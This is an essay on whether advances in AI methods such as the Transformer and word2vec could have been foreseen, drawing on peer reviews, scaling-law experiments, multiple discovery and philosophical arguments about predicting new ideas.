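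In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

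This is better evidence than the stories of word2vec and ELMo, because Cortes and Lawrence did not choose papers that had become famous. But it covers only one conference, and citations measure how widely researchers used or discussed a paper, not how good it was. A reviewer could have judged the quality of every accepted paper correctly without knowing which ones would be widely cited.

### What the reviewers saw in the Transformer

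The Transformer's inventors released their paper publicly in June 2017, while it was under review at NeurIPS. The reviewers apparently saw a version with weaker results than the one people usually cite. The abstract in the conference record gives the English–German translation score as 27.5 BLEU, just over 1 point above the best earlier ensemble, and one reviewer described the gain as about 1 point. The commonly cited version reports 28.4, 2 points above the ensemble.

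All three reviewers of the Transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues were positive. The most enthusiastic wrote that the work was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate it. This reviewer had spent a long time reimplementing the network and expected an improvement of this kind to affect the whole field of language processing almost instantly. The method did spread quickly, and a year later virtually every system in the main translation competition used a Transformer.

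The same reviewer found none of the individual techniques strikingly novel, and thought the achievement was combining them and getting the details right. Another reviewer called the architecture "entirely novel". The two opinions are compatible, since attention and most of the other parts already existed, but nobody had built a leading translation system without recurrence or convolution.

The first reviewer had to extract many of the Transformer's settings from the team's code, and found that simple gradient descent, which works well enough for an LSTM, seemed to fail on the new model. A researcher without the code who tried the Transformer with an LSTM's settings might therefore have decided that it didn't work.

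Vaswani and colleagues had argued that short paths between words should help with relations between distant words, and the second reviewer wanted them to test this on long sentences. Long texts became important soon afterwards, when Liu, Saleh and colleagues trained Transformers on thousands of tokens at a time.

All three reviewers discussed the Transformer as a system for translation, or for turning one sequence into another. None of them mentioned training it on ordinary text without translations, or making it much larger. But a conference asks reviewers to judge whether to accept a paper, not to predict what it will lead to, so these three may have had expectations they didn't write down.

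The Transformer paper did not win any of the three best paper awards that NeurIPS gave in 2017. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, told *Wired* in 2024 that one of the paper's reviews was positive, one was extremely positive and one amounted to "This is OK". Her account fits the published reviews well.

### What the inventors and OpenAI expected

The Transformer's inventors had wider ambitions for it than the reviewers discussed. They wrote in the paper's conclusion that they planned to apply the design to images, audio and video, and Uszkoreit wrote in an August 2017 article that they had already begun work on images and video. Four days after the paper's public release, seven of its eight authors released *One Model To Learn Them All*, which described a single network that learned to translate, recognise speech, label and caption images, and analyse grammar. The network combined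 attention with convolutions and a mixture of experts.

The Transformer team correctly expected attention to be useful far beyond translation. They also hoped to make text generation less sequential, but most language models still generate one token at a time. Their paper's conclusion did not mention pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text, which became the Transformer's most important use.

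OpenAI was already interested in training networks to predict text. In April 2017, two months before the Transformer appeared, Alec Radford and his colleagues trained a type of LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single number in the network's state indicated whether a review was favourable, although they had not trained it to identify this. The result suggested that a network could learn useful things just by predicting text, and that a better network might learn more.

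Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his team had understood the Transformer's advantages the day after it came out and had switched to it right away. He said this after ChatGPT had become famous, so his account may reflect hindsight bias, but it is at least consistent with OpenAI's release of GPT in June 2018, one year after the Transformer.

When OpenAI announced GPT, eight months before releasing GPT-2, it published a forecast of how the method could improve. It explained that it had trained the model for a month on a single machine with eight GPUs, using only a few thousand books. Since better prediction of text had gone together with better results on other tasks, the team thought there was significant room for improvement from more computation and data. This was a fairly clear statement of what the method would make possible, though OpenAI did not predict how large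 the improvement would be or which new abilities would appear.

Google researchers moved just as fast. Two of the Transformer's inventors worked on the decoder-only model that Liu, Saleh and colleagues published in January 2018, and BERT followed that October. Google was slower to adopt the Transformer in its products. It began using BERT in its search engine in 2019, and in 2020 its translation service still combined a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, partly because the recurrent decoder produced text faster.

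What people saw in the Transformer seems to have depended on what they were already trying to do. For someone building a translation system, it was a faster design with a slightly better score, while for a team that already wanted to train on unlabelled text, it removed the main obstacle to using more of that text. OpenAI's researchers had a use for the method that most of its other early readers did not, and they may have been no better than those readers at predicting the future in general.

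### Methods that people were equally excited about

The enthusiasm for the Transformer is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because other methods caused similar enthusiasm and did not take over. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 papers turn out to be breakthroughs, and that reviewers are excited about 8 of those 10 and about a tenth of the other 990, or 99 papers. Only 8 of the 107 exciting papers, or about 7%, would then be breakthroughs, even though the reviewers had spotted most of the breakthroughs. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one can't judge foresight from the successes alone.

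Capsule networks are a good comparison with the Transformer because both appeared at the same conference. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton designed them to recognise objects from different angles. Hinton had supervised the work on AlexNet, and *Wired* reported on his new idea under the headline "Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks".

A capsule is a small group of units that produces a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. A capsule that has detected a nose predicts what the vector for the whole face should be, and so does one that has detected a mouth. If the predictions agree, the network sends more of both capsules' output to the face capsule. It repeats this adjustment a few times for every image. The weights that control how much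 output is sent come from a softmax over scores that measure agreement with dot products, so the calculation is similar to attention.

Capsules did very well on simple images. Their error rate on handwritten digits was 0.25%, and they separated overlapping digits better than an ordinary convolutional network. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%. Sabour and colleagues noted that the first convolutional networks tried on CIFAR-10 had done about as well. By 2017, the best convolutional networks had error rates below 4%.

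A careful reader could have seen this weakness in 2017. It was harder to tell whether the weakness would last, since a new method often does worse at first than one that people have spent years improving. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described another problem in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. The operations that capsules need ran slowly on existing chips and software, which were built around large matrix multiplications. A Transformer uses these multiplications more than any other operation, so researchers could scale it up without waiting for new tools.

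The closest comparison in language is ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system that Facebook released in May 2017, five weeks before the Transformer. Jonas Gehring and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than Google's LSTM translation system and about ten times as fast. Like the Transformer, it had no recurrence, so it could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel. Its main disadvantage was that each layer combined only nearby words, so it needed several layers to connect distant ones.

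In May 2017 recurrent networks were about to lose their lead in translation to the Transformer, but a well-informed researcher had good reasons to expect convolutional networks to replace them instead. The new convolutional system was faster and more accurate than recurrent ones, it suited GPUs, and a large company had published the code. A month later, people gave largely the same reasons for being excited about the Transformer.

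## Can small experiments show which method will matter at scale?

A researcher choosing between recurrence, convolution and attention in 2017 could have trained small versions of all three and kept the best. Small tests are much cheaper than training full-sized models, but they help only if the method that does best in small models also does best in large ones. Two invented loss curves show how the best method can change with model size.

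### When the better method looks worse

Suppose the losses of an old and a new method, measured above the irreducible floor, fall with compute *C* (in FLOP) as

$$L_{\text{old}}=\frac{10}{C^{0.05}},\qquad L_{\text{new}}=\frac{15}{C^{0.06}}$$

The curves cross at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where *C* to the power 0.01 equals 1.5. In the table, a compute-equivalent gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same loss.

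| Compute | Old method's loss | New method's loss | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.78 | 1.89 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.41 | 1.43 | 0.8 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 7.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.63 | 0.54 | 19 |

A team that compared the methods only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would choose the old one. If it ran all three small sizes, it would see the new method's disadvantage shrink from 0.11 to 0.06 to 0.02, and could predict, before running larger sizes, that the new method would overtake the old one.

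Predictions from small runs are sensitive to small errors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. If the new method's loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP came out 0.02 too high, a power law through the team's first and last small runs would predict a gain of about 3 at 10²² FLOP, when the true gain is 7.6. If the loss came out 0.02 too low, the predicted gain would be about 20.

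### Where in a text the Transformer wins

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also compared LSTMs with Transformers. They trained both on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at different positions in the passage. With the same number of non-embedding parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

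This is more informative than an average loss because it points to direct access to earlier tokens as the likely source of the Transformer's advantage. It also means a test on short passages would have understated that advantage.

Comparing networks by size can give a different answer from comparing them by compute. Kaplan and colleagues tested a recurrent Transformer, which applies the same parameters repeatedly. It did slightly better than an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters, but needed more computation per parameter.

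The Transformer had already displaced the LSTM by 2020, so this test came too late to be a prediction. But Gundlach and colleagues later detected the LSTM's growing disadvantage with far less compute than training the base Transformer took in 2017. Researchers in 2017 could therefore have detected it too, if they had known which networks to compare and how to tune them.

### Improvements that other people could not reproduce

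An improvement may also depend on the code, data or settings that its inventors used. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer and compared them with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each design separately on English–German translation.

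Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not meaningfully improve the results. A gated feed-forward network lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789, but the Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, raised it to 1.863. The changes that did help were mostly minor, added parameters, slowed the model down, or had been invented using the same software that the team used. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

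Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer changes and a larger baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Of the 19 changes they tested, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven differed from it by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

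If no change has any effect, 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold still have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold, and only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed. Softpick sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm normalises at different points in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer.

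Even this result is less certain than it looks, because three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. When Zhao and colleagues compared three Softpick runs directly with the three baseline runs, the p-value was 0.0053. Multiplying it by 19 to account for the number of comparisons raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They then retrained 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Training became unstable and failed for three of them, including HybridNorm, which failed from all three random starting points. The seven promising changes that finished training remained ahead of the baseline, and the two clearly harmful ones remained behind. But the order of the seven changed a lot. Softpick dropped from first to sixth. A combination of normalised queries and keys with a gated feed-forward network came first, although its result at the smaller size had been inconclusive.

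All seven leads depend on a single baseline run at 3 billion parameters, so if that run was unlucky, all seven are overstated. But the leads were 0.9 to 1.7 points, which is large compared with the random variation at the smaller size. The smaller experiment was therefore fairly good for predicting whether a change would help, but poor for predicting which change would help most.

### Rankings that changed with size

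Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, varied the size much more. They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design could differ from one size to the next. These are some of their scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
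|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | n/a |
| Switch Transformer | 63.8 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |

On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer scored slightly higher than the ordinary Transformer at the two smallest sizes but 3.2 points lower at the largest. Its lead at small sizes may have been chance, and it was already behind on the SQuAD reading test, but a team that tested only small models on SuperGLUE would have had no reason to reject it.

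The Performer replaces standard attention with an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It was far behind at every model size, so the tiny model's results alone would have been enough to rule it out for these tasks. In small experiments, large failures are easier to detect than small differences between good methods.

The Switch Transformer, which uses a mixture of experts, is a more worrying case. Its 7-point lead at the smallest size became a 6-point deficit at the largest. Someone extending that curve would have concluded that mixtures of experts were a bad choice for large models, yet many large models now use them. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled up the largest Switch model poorly and that it did not represent the design's potential, so the curve partly reflected how they had enlarged the model.

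### Recurrent networks at larger scale

Since then, two teams have used much larger experiments to test whether recurrent networks can compete with Transformers again. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) studied xLSTM, a revised LSTM that can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. They did 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with a Transformer based on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Each run used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

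xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute that Beck and colleagues tested. They attribute this to its recurrent step, which needs less compute and so leaves more for a larger network. Most of their runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a fairly large amount of compute. As passages got longer, the best size for a Transformer with a fixed amount of compute shrank, while the best size for xLSTM hardly changed.

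The researchers work at Johannes Kepler University Linz and the company NXAI, and they include designers of xLSTM and Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the team did check that its Transformers followed a previously published scaling pattern. A low average loss also doesn't show that a recurrent network can retrieve exact details from a long text, which is hard for any network with a fixed-size state.

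A hybrid network keeps some attention layers for this purpose. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one with Olmo 3, an open Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores information in a table of numbers. For each token, the layer shrinks the old entries, revises whatever it had stored under a similar key, and adds the new value. Because the new table is a linear function of the old one, the layer can still process many tokens in parallel during training.

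At 7 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion training tokens, the hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. After the team adapted both models to long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with 64,000-token texts, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The two models differed in a few other settings, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

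In smaller experiments, the team also tested a purely recurrent version with no attention. Its fitted curve gave the lowest loss at small sizes, but the hybrid's curve gave a lower loss at medium and large sizes. A team that tested only small models might therefore have removed attention completely.

### How far a curve can be extended

The Olmo experiments also provide a good test of extrapolation. Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with between 60 million and about 1 billion parameters, then compared the predictions with full-sized models:

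| Model | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.28% |
| Transformer, 7 billion parameters | 2.16 | 2.17 | 0.28% |
| Transformer, 32 billion parameters | 2.05 | 2.02 | 1.69% |

The 32-billion-parameter model took about a thousand times as much compute as the largest run used for the fit, by the six-operations rule. An error below 2% when extrapolating that far is impressive, and makes scaling laws useful for planning a large training run.

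Choosing between methods is harder than predicting a model's loss, because good methods can have very similar losses. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid and the Transformer differed in loss by only 0.03, about the same as the error in the predicted loss of the 32-billion-parameter model. At 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves put the hybrid ahead by 0.042, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 0.14 ahead to 0.06 behind. So the small experiments could predict a large model's loss quite accurately without establishing which design would be better.

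Merrill and colleagues got a clearer result by assuming that all designs have the same exponents. The constant *B*, which sets how much loss comes from limited data, was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With the shared exponent of 0.22, the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to bring that part of the loss to the same level. But the assumption rules out one method improving faster with scale, as in the invented example. When the team let the exponents vary, the data were too noisy to show whether they differed.

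A good fit doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. Kaplan and colleagues found trends that spanned more than six orders of magnitude, and they concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. The Chinchilla team later put the exponent at about 0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first exponent gives a model about 155 times larger, and the second gives one about 32 times larger.

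A serious fault can also have little effect on the loss. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, the loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but the average score on their 12 tests fell by 16 percentage points.

### Unequal tuning

Every scaling curve depends on how well researchers tuned the method. In the invented example, if poor settings widened the gap between the new method's loss and the floor by 5% at every size, the curves would cross at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 4 × 10¹⁷. The team would then need about 130 times as much compute to see the new method take the lead.

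Poor tuning can also change the slope. The best learning rate usually depends on the size of the network. If a team uses a good rule to adjust the learning rate with size for Transformers but one fixed value for a new design, the new design may fall further behind as it grows, which will look like a worse exponent.

Differences in tuning usually favour the established method, because people have spent years finding good settings for it. Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary Transformer improved fastest with compute among their ten designs, but they trained all ten with a setup that closely followed one developed for an ordinary Transformer. The bias can also favour newer methods. Melis and colleagues' retuned LSTM beat newer designs that had seemed better, and Beck and colleagues trained their Transformers with settings derived from those of an earlier xLSTM model.

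Narang and colleagues tested how much tuning could help a method that had done badly. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a recurrent design whose inventors had reported better results than the original Transformer's. Only two did better than the initial configuration. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

They kept the settings fixed for almost all the other methods, arguing that a truly useful improvement should not need careful tuning. That argument would have counted against the Transformer, which seemed to fail when a reviewer in 2017 trained it the way people trained LSTMs. They also argued that if tuning were the main problem, a few more methods should have happened to suit the fixed settings. This argument is fairly strong, since so few methods helped.

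## Would someone else soon have found the same methods?

Small experiments can only compare methods that someone has already thought of. If several groups are close to the same new method, one of them will probably find it soon, so it is easier to predict when the method will appear than who will find it. If only one group is close, the timing depends on what a few people choose to work on.

### Multiple discovery

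In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each developed calculus. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors (quoted in Kelly 2010).

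Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". Merton thought that when only one person makes a discovery, it is usually because that person made it before others who would have made it too.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people have to work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it. If funders supported only one team to avoid duplication, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not happen for years. Merton also thought exceptional scientists mattered, because it would take many others to make all the discoveries that one of them made.

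Loose descriptions can make different inventions look alike. The Roots of Progress gives the example of Hero's engine, an ancient device spun by steam. It had no piston and could not have pumped out a mine, yet some people conclude from it that the ancient world had steam engines. The word "attention" causes the same problem because it describes both a small addition to a recurrent network and the main operation of a Transformer.

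A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology found that for 2.9% of proteins, more than one team had independently worked out the structure.

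If someone drops an idea and the chance that another person publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. But this rate is an average over mostly ordinary research, and New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is more common when people know in advance that an idea will be important. So for word2vec and the Transformer, it matters whether other teams already had the same goal.

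### Word2vec and its closest rival

Mnih and Kavukcuoglu produced word vectors about as good as word2vec's in the year word2vec appeared. Their two models make the same kinds of prediction as CBOW and skip-gram. They trained the one that resembles skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia for about four days on a single processor core. Its best vectors solved 64.0% of Google's analogy questions, while skip-gram had scored 65.6% with four times as much text and about 75 times as much computing time.

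They also trained both kinds of model on the same Wikipedia text, with vectors of 100 numbers, because the earlier training texts differed. Their model solved 41.3% of the questions after 7.3 hours of training, and skip-gram solved 32.6% after 12.3 hours. They had to write their own version of skip-gram because Google had not yet released its program, and Google's version might have done better.

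Mnih and Kavukcuoglu did not develop their models independently. They wrote that Mikolov and colleagues' excellent results had inspired their work, and they described their models as simpler counterparts of CBOW and skip-gram. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer complained that the paper mentioned Mikolov and colleagues' work about 20 times and looked like a rebuttal to it.

Earlier work is better evidence that other teams could have developed word2vec. In 2007 Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton published a language model without a hidden layer, and two years later they made such a model faster by arranging the vocabulary as a tree. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston had used the words on both sides of a target word in 2008. In 2012 Mnih and Yee Whye Teh trained a model without a hidden layer using noise-contrastive estimation, which Mikolov and colleagues later simplified into negative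 sampling.

When reviewers asked what was new compared with the 2012 paper, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu replied that they had aimed for good word vectors rather than good predictions. They had also used 30 times as much text and a vocabulary ten times as large. So by 2012 another researcher had a suitable model and a fast way to train it, but had not used them to produce word vectors on a large scale.

The same history also gives a reason to doubt that someone else would have done this quickly. Most of the necessary parts existed by 2009, and Google had trained n-gram models on 2 trillion tokens in 2007, yet nobody released anything like word2vec until 2013. The Roots of Progress calls inventions that could have come much earlier "ideas behind their time", and gives the bicycle and the cotton gin as examples. People had overlooked this idea for four years and could have overlooked it for another.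 On the other hand, interest in word vectors was growing by 2013, and the first comparison of several sets of them had appeared only in 2010.

### What the Transformer's forerunners had

Four earlier designs each had some of the Transformer's main features:

| Design | Trains without recurrence | Words attend to others in the same text | Stacked attention layers | Writes text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
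| Fast-weight networks (early 1990s) | No | Similar operation, no softmax | No | No |
| Decomposable attention (2016) | Yes | Optional | No | No |
| Self-attentive sentence embedding (2017) | No | No | No | No |
| ConvS2S (2017) | Yes | No | Yes, to the source text | Yes |
| Transformer (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks are the oldest. One network reads a sequence and, at each step, changes the weights of a second network. In one version, it produces two vectors, which we can call a key *k* and a value *v*, and adds the product *vk*ᵀ to a table of weights. Multiplying the table by a query *q* then gives

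$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)q=\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i$$

The right-hand side is a sum of values weighted by the dot products of their keys with the query, which is attention without the softmax. Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed this out in 2021. But the softmax matters because it lets a Transformer give almost all the weight to one word. The table also has a fixed size, so new entries interfere with old ones. Schmidhuber tested the idea only on very small problems. Some recent recurrent layers, including the one in Olmo Hybrid, use improved versions of this table.

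Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google designed decomposable attention to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It matches each word in one sentence with the words in the other, compares the matched words and adds up the results, all without recurrence. An optional first step uses self-attention, in which the words in each sentence attend to one another. That step raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.8%, which was little evidence that a much larger network could rely mainly on self-attention. The model had only one such step, and it could label a pair of sentences but not write one.

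Zhouhan Lin and colleagues at the University of Montreal and IBM represented a sentence with several sets of attention weights, somewhat like the Transformer's heads. But their model needed an LSTM to read the sentence first. It computed the weights by scoring each LSTM output separately with trained parameters, rather than by comparing the words with one another.

ConvS2S, by Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook, was the complete system closest to the Transformer. It already had residual connections, learned position vectors and an attention step in every decoder layer. It lacked self-attention, so words in the same sentence affected one another only through convolutions.

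Rediscovery was less likely than the other forerunners suggest, because the teams overlapped. Jakob Uszkoreit helped invent decomposable attention and also proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in what became the Transformer. If he had worked on something else, both might never have been developed. According to a note in "Attention Is All You Need", Noam Shazeer proposed multi-head attention, the scaling of the dot products and the sine-wave position signal, while Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models.

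However, other teams were clearly also trying to reduce step-by-step computation. DeepMind's ByteNet, Facebook's ConvS2S and an earlier Google design, the Extended Neural GPU, all replaced recurrence with convolution. With so many people working on the problem, the chance that someone would solve it in a given year was probably far above 2 or 3%. But since all three teams chose convolution, the Transformer's solution was much less widely shared than its goal.

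### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. One of her examples is convolutional networks, which researchers had developed by the end of the 1980s. They became dominant in image recognition only after 2012, when people trained them on GPUs designed for video games.

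The Transformer benefited in a similar way. Bahdanau and colleagues had computed attention scores with a small neural network, while Vaswani and colleagues used dot products. The two methods need a similar amount of computation in theory, but dot products were much faster in practice because programmers had already written very efficient code for multiplying matrices. Unscaled dot products gave worse results for long keys, so the team added a scaling step to correct this.

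If Hooker is right, it is more likely that someone else would have found a design like the Transformer. By 2017, anyone using GPUs had a strong reason to replace step-by-step processing with large matrix multiplications. Schmidhuber had no such hardware in the early 1990s, so even a complete description of the Transformer would have been of little practical use.

But the argument also suggests that a different method could have won. Convolutional networks suited GPUs too, and researchers later found recurrent designs that can process a training text in parallel. If these had received years of improvement before anyone tried a network made mainly of self-attention, the newcomer might have looked unimpressive in its first tests. (Word2vec depended less on special hardware, since it ran on ordinary processors.)

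### How much the inventors added

In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, meaning discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The answers are opinions, not historical research, but several of their arguments apply to language models.

One reader compared Einstein's two theories of relativity. Einstein thought special relativity was ready to be discovered in 1905. General relativity was much further ahead of its time, and the reader argued that the only people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, did so because they were following Einstein's work. Similarly, the work of a rival who was following Mikolov doesn't show that word2vec would have appeared without Mikolov.

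Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for decades, until several rediscovered them. One reader concluded that Mendel deserved the credit but may have had little effect on when biology advanced. Fast-weight networks may be similar, since the Transformer paper doesn't cite them and the Transformer's inventors drew on the form of attention developed by Bahdanau and colleagues.

A third argument concerned Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One reader thought that others might have published his main ideas at about the same time, but that Shannon opened a field and largely completed it at once, which usually takes 5 to 10 people between 5 and 20 years. The Transformer was also unusually complete when it appeared. Without the team that developed it, self-attention, multiple heads and suitable training settings might have arrived in separate papers over several years,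 each with a modest gain.

### A rough estimate of the delay

Any estimate of how much later others would have found these methods is a judgement, because it can't be tested. For word2vec, a delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, since Mnih and his colleagues had most of the method by 2012 and it needed little computing power. The upper end allows for the fact that people had the parts for years without combining them. A free program that was as easy to use might have taken longer to appear, because releasing one was a separate decision.

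For the Transformer, the delay depends on what counts as the same method. ConvS2S, a fast translation system without recurrence, came out five weeks earlier, so a system of that kind would not have been delayed. A network made mainly of self-attention, with results as good as the Transformer's, would probably have taken another one to three years. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median delay of one year means a 50% chance each year, and a median of three years means about 20%. At 20% a year, there would be a one-in-three chance that nobody had succeeded after five years.

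If the Transformer had come later, not everything that followed would have been delayed by the same amount. ELMo and ULMFiT showed the value of pretraining in 2018 with LSTMs, so researchers would still have had a reason to train larger language models. They would have needed more compute for the same results, and if Gundlach and colleagues' curves are right, that disadvantage would have grown as compute budgets rose, giving them more reason to look for a replacement for the LSTM.

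## Can the next breakthrough in method be predicted?

Predicting the Transformer's successor is harder than estimating how soon someone else would have found the Transformer, because we already know what the Transformer is. A cautious forecaster might say only that an important new method will probably arrive within a few years. A bolder one might pick a winner among methods already proposed, or describe a method nobody has thought of yet. Some philosophers have argued that it is impossible in principle to describe a future idea in advance. Even if they are right, the other two kinds of forecast may still be possible.

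### Why predicting an idea can mean inventing it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no laws of history could let anyone predict its course. New knowledge strongly affects history, he reasoned, and we cannot use any rational or scientific method to predict what we will come to know.

Alasdair MacIntyre used the example of the wheel to defend the premise about knowledge in *After Virtue* (1981). Anyone who predicted the wheel in detail before it existed would have had to explain what it was, and would have invented it by doing so. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre counted radically new concepts among four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are that people can't foresee all their own decisions, that they react to one another as in a game, and that small accidents can have large effects.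 The Transformer, for example, depended partly on what a few people at Google chose to work on.

A discovery can also be easy to explain afterwards even if it could not have been predicted, as Dallas Baptist University's study guide *After Virtue, 3rd edition* points out. In May 2017, a forecaster who had correctly identified the weakness of recurrent networks might well have expected convolution to replace them.

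In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) gives another reason for pessimism: the concepts needed for a prediction may not exist yet. Aristotle, for example, could not have understood modern genetics without first learning a great deal of later science.

A translation researcher in 2016 had the concepts needed to predict the Transformer. The researcher knew about attention and residual connections and could have understood a one-page description of the network, but could not have known whether it would work. Testing an idea in machine learning takes months, even when stating it takes only a minute. MacIntyre's argument therefore still allows a useful kind of prediction, because people may be able to tell which of the ideas already proposed will succeed.

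### How often breakthroughs arrive

Rescher sees no difficulty in predicting that people will make a discovery, only in predicting what it will be. He points out that less precise forecasts are safer. A guess that a tree is 25 feet tall is probably a little wrong, but a guess that it is between 15 and 35 feet is very likely right. But even a vague forecast can fail. Rescher's example is the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that people could ever tap much energy from inside the atom.

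The simplest way to forecast an arrival is to count earlier ones. Suppose that breakthroughs happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of none in the next *t* years is *e* to the power −*rt*, so the chance of at least one is

$$P=1-e^{-rt}$$

Two breakthroughs in ten years give a rate of 0.2 per year. Over three years *rt* is 0.6, so the chance of none is 55% and the chance of at least one is 45%. With five breakthroughs in ten years, *rt* is 1.5 and the chance of at least one is 78%.

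Both counts are defensible for the ten years from 2013 to 2022:

| What counts as a breakthrough | Number | Chance of another within three years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network designs (the Transformer) | 1 | 26% | 1–81% |
| Word2vec and the Transformer | 2 | 45% | 7–89% |
| Those two, pretraining, the Chinchilla rule and human feedback | 5 | 78% | 39–97% |

The intervals are wide because a few events give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. They don't account for uncertainty about what to count or which years to choose. The table's period begins in the year word2vec was published. If it ran from 2014 to 2023 instead, the middle row would contain only the Transformer, and that row's 45% would fall to 26%.

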